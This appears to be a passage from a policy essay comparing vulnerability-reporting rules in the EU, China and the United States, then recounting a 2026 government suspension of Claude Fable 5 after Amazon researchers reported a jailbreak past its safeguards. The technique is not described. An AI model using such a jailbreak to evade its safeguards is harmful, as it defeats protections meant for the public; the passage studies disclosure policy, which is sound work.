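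Critics say that China uses the reports to attack other countries. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* describes the law as part of a shift towards treating flaws as strategic resources. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary and Del Rosso's study shows that information from the reports reaches state-sponsored hackers. Outsiders can rarely trace an attack to a particular report, as the SharePoint case showed. Still, the rules give the state early details of flaws that perhaps nobody else is exploiting, and such flaws are more useful for an attack than most of those that EU makers must report.

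The law applies to companies that provide network products or run networks in China, according to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. A US company's Chinese subsidiary could face fines for failing to report a flaw, while breaking US export rules on cybersecurity information can lead to criminal charges. A US robot maker with engineers in Shanghai may want to decide before a flaw report arrives which of them can see it.

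Unitree is a Chinese company, so a foreigner who reports a flaw to it should assume that the ministry will have a description within two days. The finder still has to tell Unitree, because only Unitree can repair its firmware, but can hold back the proof of concept unless the company's engineers need it. A finder outside China could also tell CERT/CC on the same day, so that people who can warn operators elsewhere can start as early as the Chinese authorities.

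### The American clearinghouse

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to find and check software flaws, keep groups from duplicating each other's searches, and decide which repairs should come first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

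The government launched this clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. Anthropic had already promised to join, but there is little public evidence yet of how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix. CISA moved faster on another part of the order, which asked for new directives on defending federal systems, and issued its directive on security updates eight days after the president signed.

The order doesn't specify how long a flaw may stay secret, or whether the government may use one for spying before a fix exists. The NSA's role raises the second question, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A company can decline to share a flaw, which gives it some protection that makers in China don't have.

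| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a maker have to report? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What triggers a report? | Malicious exploitation or a severe incident | Learning of a flaw | The company's own choice |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | None |
| Who receives it? | A national CSIRT and ENISA, then other CSIRTs | The industry ministry | The clearinghouse |
| Does it cover a robot attack seen only in a laboratory? | Usually not | Yes, once a maker in China knows about the flaw | Only if the company shares it |

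### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

None of these systems was designed to receive a report of a jailbreak in an AI model, but the US government had to deal with one ten days after the executive order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for cyber defence, but it has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

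Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

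#### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, including its one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions "normal defenders would ask". She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Her view carries some weight because she is an outside expert, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

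The administration's side is harder to examine because its officials mostly spoke anonymously. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to a Tom's Hardware report listed in *Fable 5 is back* (2026).

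Anthropic and the administration seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, which other models could also produce. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of the standard set by Mythos. If officials saw a small gap in Fable's safeguards as a sign that someone might soon reach the full power of Mythos, tests with weaker models would not have reassured them. Anthropic had some evidence against this fear, since testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But someone could still find one later, as Anthropic acknowledged.

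#### How the model came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited the negotiations with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the jailbreak offered attackers nothing new, the classifier inconvenienced programmers while protecting almost nobody. The company says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, which makes the emergency harder to understand.

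As conditions of the models' return, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. The executive order had said that its section on AI models created no mandatory licence for releasing them, but one person told Axios that the export controls amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the government had no set process for approving models.

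### Reporting without an agreed scale

The government issued its order less than a day after Amazon's call, while CERT/CC says that acknowledging a report usually takes 24 to 48 hours. Acting quickly makes sense if a report is right about a grave danger, but most reports describe smaller problems. Shutdowns ordered on a quick judgement will therefore often be mistaken, even if such judgements are fairly accurate overall.

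Suppose, as an invented example, that one jailbreak report in 20 is grave, and that officials working overnight recognise 90% of the grave ones but also mistake 20% of the others for grave. Only about 19% of their shutdowns would be justified. If they took two more days to reproduce each attack and compare it with what other models can do, and this cut the mistakes to 2%, about 70% would be justified. That delay would be too dangerous if attackers were already using the jailbreak, so officials need a faster procedure for that case.

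A shared severity scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale only after the suspension. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get the lowest rating. The government might have rejected that rating, because the draft measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, while officials seem to have worried about what might come next. Both sides would have to agree in advance on who does the scoring and whether a possible future jailbreak counts. Without that agreement, a company can rate its own flaw as harmless, and a government can call any flaw a national security threat without giving reasons.

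They would also have to agree on what each rating leads to. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so they were a poor fit for a flaw in a product with users everywhere. A request to block one technique within two days, followed by a partial restriction if the company refused, would have disrupted far fewer people. Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the company got a fair chance to block the technique, and a written procedure would at least have left a record.

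The lack of a procedure may affect finders too. Someone who thinks a report to the government will shut down a product used by millions may keep quiet about a minor flaw. A rival company may exaggerate one to gain an advantage. Axios doesn't name the other companies that called officials, so readers can't tell whether any of them stood to gain.

Someone reporting a robot jailbreak to a government can reduce the risk of an overreaction by stating how often the attack works, which machines it works on, how badly those machines could hurt someone, and whether anyone has used it outside a laboratory. It would also help to have a coordinator reproduce the attack first, unless people are already in danger.

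Before ordering a model offline, officials would also need to know whether the robots that run on it would stop safely. A robot that runs on a hosted model may lose the ability to plan when the model goes offline, perhaps while it is crossing a road or carrying something heavy near a patient. The robot's maker should know whether it would stop safely, but the model's developer may not.
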